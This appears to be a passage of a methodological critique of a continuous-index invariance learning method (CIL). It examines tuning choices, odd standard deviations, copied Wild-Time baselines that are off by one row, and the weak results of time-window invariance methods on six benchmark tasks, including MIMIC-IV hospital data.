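The main table shows the result for 128 units, which has the highest test accuracy of the five sizes and the lowest accuracy on the training hours. Choosing the size with the highest accuracy on the training hours would have given 256 units and a test accuracy of 68.12%. That is 1.6 points above binned IRMv1, a little over one standard error. The average test accuracy over all five sizes is 68.6%.

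The penalty weight matters less. Test accuracy stays within half a point of 70.4% for weights from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and is still 67.6% at 100. This is a strength, since other invariance penalties often need careful tuning. But accuracy on the training hours is highest at the smallest weight, so selecting the weight by that accuracy would again give the wrong one.

Lin and colleagues list their method's settings for each dataset, with penalty weights from 100 for the portraits to 100,000 for house prices, but do not say how they chose them. They do not list the settings of the competing methods. Readers therefore cannot tell whether all the methods were tuned equally, or whether the test data guided any of the tuning.

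Lin and colleagues also try a version of CIL in which $h$ and $g$ minimize the absolute error instead of the squared error, so they predict the median index instead of the mean. This version scores 77.98% on house prices, 76.54% on insurance and 68.51% on the server data. The squared-error version scores 1.3 points higher on house prices and 2.8 points higher on the server data, but 1.5 points lower on insurance. Both versions beat every competitor in the main table on all three datasets, though the size of the lead depends on the loss. On house prices, the absolute-error version leads ZIN by less than one standard error.

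The standard deviation of 0.04 points is also odd. It amounts to about four of the 9,000 test records (300 minutes with 30 records each). Yet the same runs differ by 1.65 points on the training hours, and no other network size gives a spread below one point. A classifier that gives nearly every test record the same label would produce such agreement. Lin and colleagues do not report the share of the more common label between 10:00 and 15:00, which would show whether this happened.

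The class shares are also missing for insurance, where they could matter even more. If a quarter of the claims were fraudulent, a rule that calls every claim honest would be right 75% of the time and match CIL. Accuracy on fraud detection is hard to interpret without the class shares, and separate error rates for fraudulent and honest claims would have been more informative.

### An index that is also a cause or an input

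If the index affects the label directly, CIL's assumption fails. Giving the index to the network as an input does not fix this, because the penalty then vanishes.

In the heart-disease task, the domain index is cholesterol, a recognized risk factor, so it probably carries information about the diagnosis beyond the patient's age, symptoms and other measurements. Lin and colleagues show that the share of positive diagnoses changes with cholesterol. When they reweight the patients so that both classes have equal weight in every 20-unit cholesterol interval, CIL scores 84.12% on the test patients instead of 84.79%, so balancing the classes doesn't help. Balancing does not remove a direct effect, though, because the label could still depend on cholesterol among patients with the same features.

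For insurance, it is also unclear whether age is among the 13 features of a claim, which include demographics. For house prices, the index is a listed variable, but the label is ambiguous. It uses the average selling price "in the same year", which could mean the year of construction or the year of sale. Only averaging by year of construction removes a general trend in price from older to newer houses.

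The server task fits the assumption best, because the minute of the day probably affects CPU use only through the traffic and the number of containers, which are among the ten features. CIL's lead is also largest on this task, so the results across tasks at least do not contradict the theory. But the task's test period was chosen because the workload varies most then.

### Copied baselines for the portraits

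The portraits come from *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of gradual change over time. Lin and colleagues trained only CIL on them and copied the accuracies of the other methods. Several copied values are off by one row in both the preprint and the published version. The 59.34% printed for IRM belongs to CORAL, a method that aligns the mean and covariance of the features. IRM's actual accuracy in the worst period is 64.42%. The 68.53% printed for CORAL belongs to LISA, a method missing from the copied table.

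The "ID" column, which is meant to show accuracy in the training period, is also wrong. For the competing methods it contains the average accuracy over the test years. It lists ERM at 79.50%, but ERM's accuracy on held-out portraits from the training years is 97.99%. CIL's figure in that column is 82.89%. If this is also an average over the test years, CIL is behind LISA (83.65%) and stochastic weight averaging (84.25%), which averages a network's weights along its training path.

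After these corrections, the best competitor in the worst period is still fine-tuning, which trains on the years in order, so the latest ones have the most influence. Its accuracy is 69.62%, 1.6 points below CIL's. But an appendix of Yao and colleagues lists the same two figures, 81.98% on average and 69.62% in the worst period, as the results of ordinary training (ERM), so one of the two attributions must be wrong. If the appendix were right, CIL's lead over ordinary training would be 1.6 points instead of 8.1.

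CIL's result comes without a standard deviation. For IRM with time windows, the standard deviation in the worst period is 4.4 points over three runs, so chance could easily produce a lead of 1.6 points.

The split between training and test years matters at least as much as the method. Yao and colleagues tried splits with 40% to 80% of the data in the training period and kept the one with the largest drop for ERM. This makes the test demanding, but it favours ERM's competitors, because part of an unusually large drop is due to chance. With the split that Cai and colleagues used, ERM had 91% accuracy.

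Every CIL result comes from one such split. Yao and colleagues define an alternative, in which a model trains up to each date in turn and predicts the next $K$ periods. With $R_{i,j}$ as the accuracy in period $j$ of a model trained up to period $i$, and $|\mathcal T|$ starting dates, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|\,K}\sum_{i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{i+K} R_{i,j}.$$

A lead that remained under this average could not be due to a lucky choice of date. The house price, portrait and insurance age data would all allow this test.

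### Windows of time on six tasks

The broader evidence on binned methods also comes from Yao and colleagues, who were not proposing a method of their own. They compared 13 approaches on six tasks. For the invariance methods, they slid a window of $L$ consecutive timestamps over the training period and treated each position as a domain, so neighbouring domains overlap. These versions have the suffix "-T". CORAL-T is designed for marginal invariance, IRM-T uses the IRMv1 penalty, and GroupDRO-T minimizes the loss in the worst window. The table gives average performance over the test years, measured by accuracy in per cent for every task except mortality. For mortality it gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance in per cent that a patient who dies gets a higher risk score than one who survives.

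| Task | ERM | IRM-T | CORAL-T | GroupDRO-T | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from portraits | 79.50 | 80.46 | 77.53 | 77.06 | 81.98 |
| Land use from satellite images | 54.07 | 45.00 | 49.43 | 43.87 | 44.25 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 61.33 | 56.53 | 57.31 | 56.12 | 62.19 |
| Death in hospital | 72.89 | 76.16 | 77.98 | 76.88 | 63.37 |
| Topic of a news headline | 70.42 | 70.21 | 70.05 | 69.53 | 69.59 |
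| Subject of a preprint from its title | 45.94 | 35.75 | 42.32 | 39.06 | 50.31 |

The three window methods beat ERM in four of 18 comparisons. Three of those wins are on hospital deaths, where ERM's standard deviation is 9 points, so the gains of 3 to 5 points could be due to chance. The losses on satellite images and preprints reach 10 points and are many times their standard errors. Yao and colleagues conclude that no method they tried is consistently more robust than ERM. IRM also did worse than ERM on the recorded data of He and colleagues.

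Noise in small domains does not explain IRM-T's poor results. The windows for news headlines hold at least 14,000 training examples each, and those for preprints more than 200,000. If scarce data per domain were the main obstacle to invariance learning on real data, IRM-T should have done well on these datasets. CIL removes that obstacle, so its advantage over the binned methods may not carry over to large datasets. Lin and colleagues tried only one of these six tasks, the portraits, which is one of the two on which IRM-T had a higher average than ERM.

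The width and overlap of the windows affect the results, but adjusting them does not fix the methods. On satellite images, IRM-T gains 3.5 points when the window shrinks from three years to two, and 4.7 points when the windows no longer overlap, but it remains more than 4 points below ERM. On the portraits, the same changes lower its accuracy by 1 and 3 points. No single window works for both datasets, and choosing the right one requires data from the future.

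On the satellite data, part of the loss may come from how the window methods sample training images. They sample every window equally often, although the number of images per year ranges from about 1,300 to 21,000. This gives images from the sparse early years much more weight than ERM does, even though the later years probably resemble the test years more closely.

The tuning may also have limited how well the penalties worked. Yao and colleagues chose settings by cross-validation on held-out examples from the training years. This is fair, since nobody has labels from the future, but it favors models that use features that work only in those years. IRM-T got a penalty weight of 1 on every dataset. In the running example, a weight below about 13 still favors the pooled fit over the rule that uses only shape. So these results show that invariance penalties do not help when settings are chosen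 realistically, but they are weaker evidence of what a strong penalty could achieve.

On the preprints, the assumption that the relation between words and label stays constant looks wrong. Yao and colleagues mention that the phrase "neural network attack" used to belong to computer security and later became common in machine learning, so the same title can have a different correct label depending on the year. Methods that look for a constant relation score 3.6 to 10.2 points below ERM, while fine-tuning, which favours recent years, scores 4.4 points above it.

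CORAL-T has an additional difficulty because label frequencies change over time on all the benchmark's classification datasets. Matching the features across windows then forces some error, as Zhao and colleagues' lower bound shows for exactly aligned features. CORAL-T performs worse than ERM on five of the six tasks.

The window methods get much worse with less data. Yao and colleagues repeated the experiments with 30% of each training year instead of 90%. On the portraits, ERM fell by 2.5 points to 77%, while all three window methods fell to about 60%. The window methods reached only 75% to 78% in the training years, compared with 94% for ERM, so they had learned less altogether. These results fit the argument about noisy domains. However, GroupDRO-T and IRM-T have the same test accuracy and standard deviation to the second decimal, so one of the two entries must be a copying error.

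### Hospital records with four dates

A time index suits medicine because treatments, coding habits and patients change over the years, but the public data often have coarse dates. To protect patients' privacy, MIMIC-IV, the source of both hospital tasks above, gives the year of admission only within a three-year range. The benchmark therefore has four dates, two for training and two for testing.

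A continuous index has no advantage over group labels when there are only two training dates, because there is no order or distance left to use. Sliding windows also make little sense. Yao and colleagues list three or four windows of length three for these tasks, but their formula allows none with two timestamps, so it is unclear which domains the methods compared.

It is also unclear whether the drop in readmission accuracy after 2013 is a distribution shift. To check that performance drops come from change over time and not from harder examples, Yao and colleagues also trained ERM on data from all periods. This raised results on the test years in five tasks, including by 18 points for hospital deaths and about 13 for the portraits, but lowered readmission accuracy from 61.3% to 57.2%. Since data from the test period did not help the model predict that period, there may be no shift for an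 invariance method to correct.

Yao and colleagues also cite a 2022 clinical study in *Scientific Reports* by Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, which covers more outcomes on MIMIC-IV: death, length of stay, sepsis and the need for invasive ventilation. According to Yao and colleagues, domain generalization and unsupervised adaptation methods produced less robust models than ERM in that study. Because of the three-year ranges, such methods have to work with groups of years. The study is therefore further evidence against binned methods in medicine, but it does not show how a method with exact dates would have performed.
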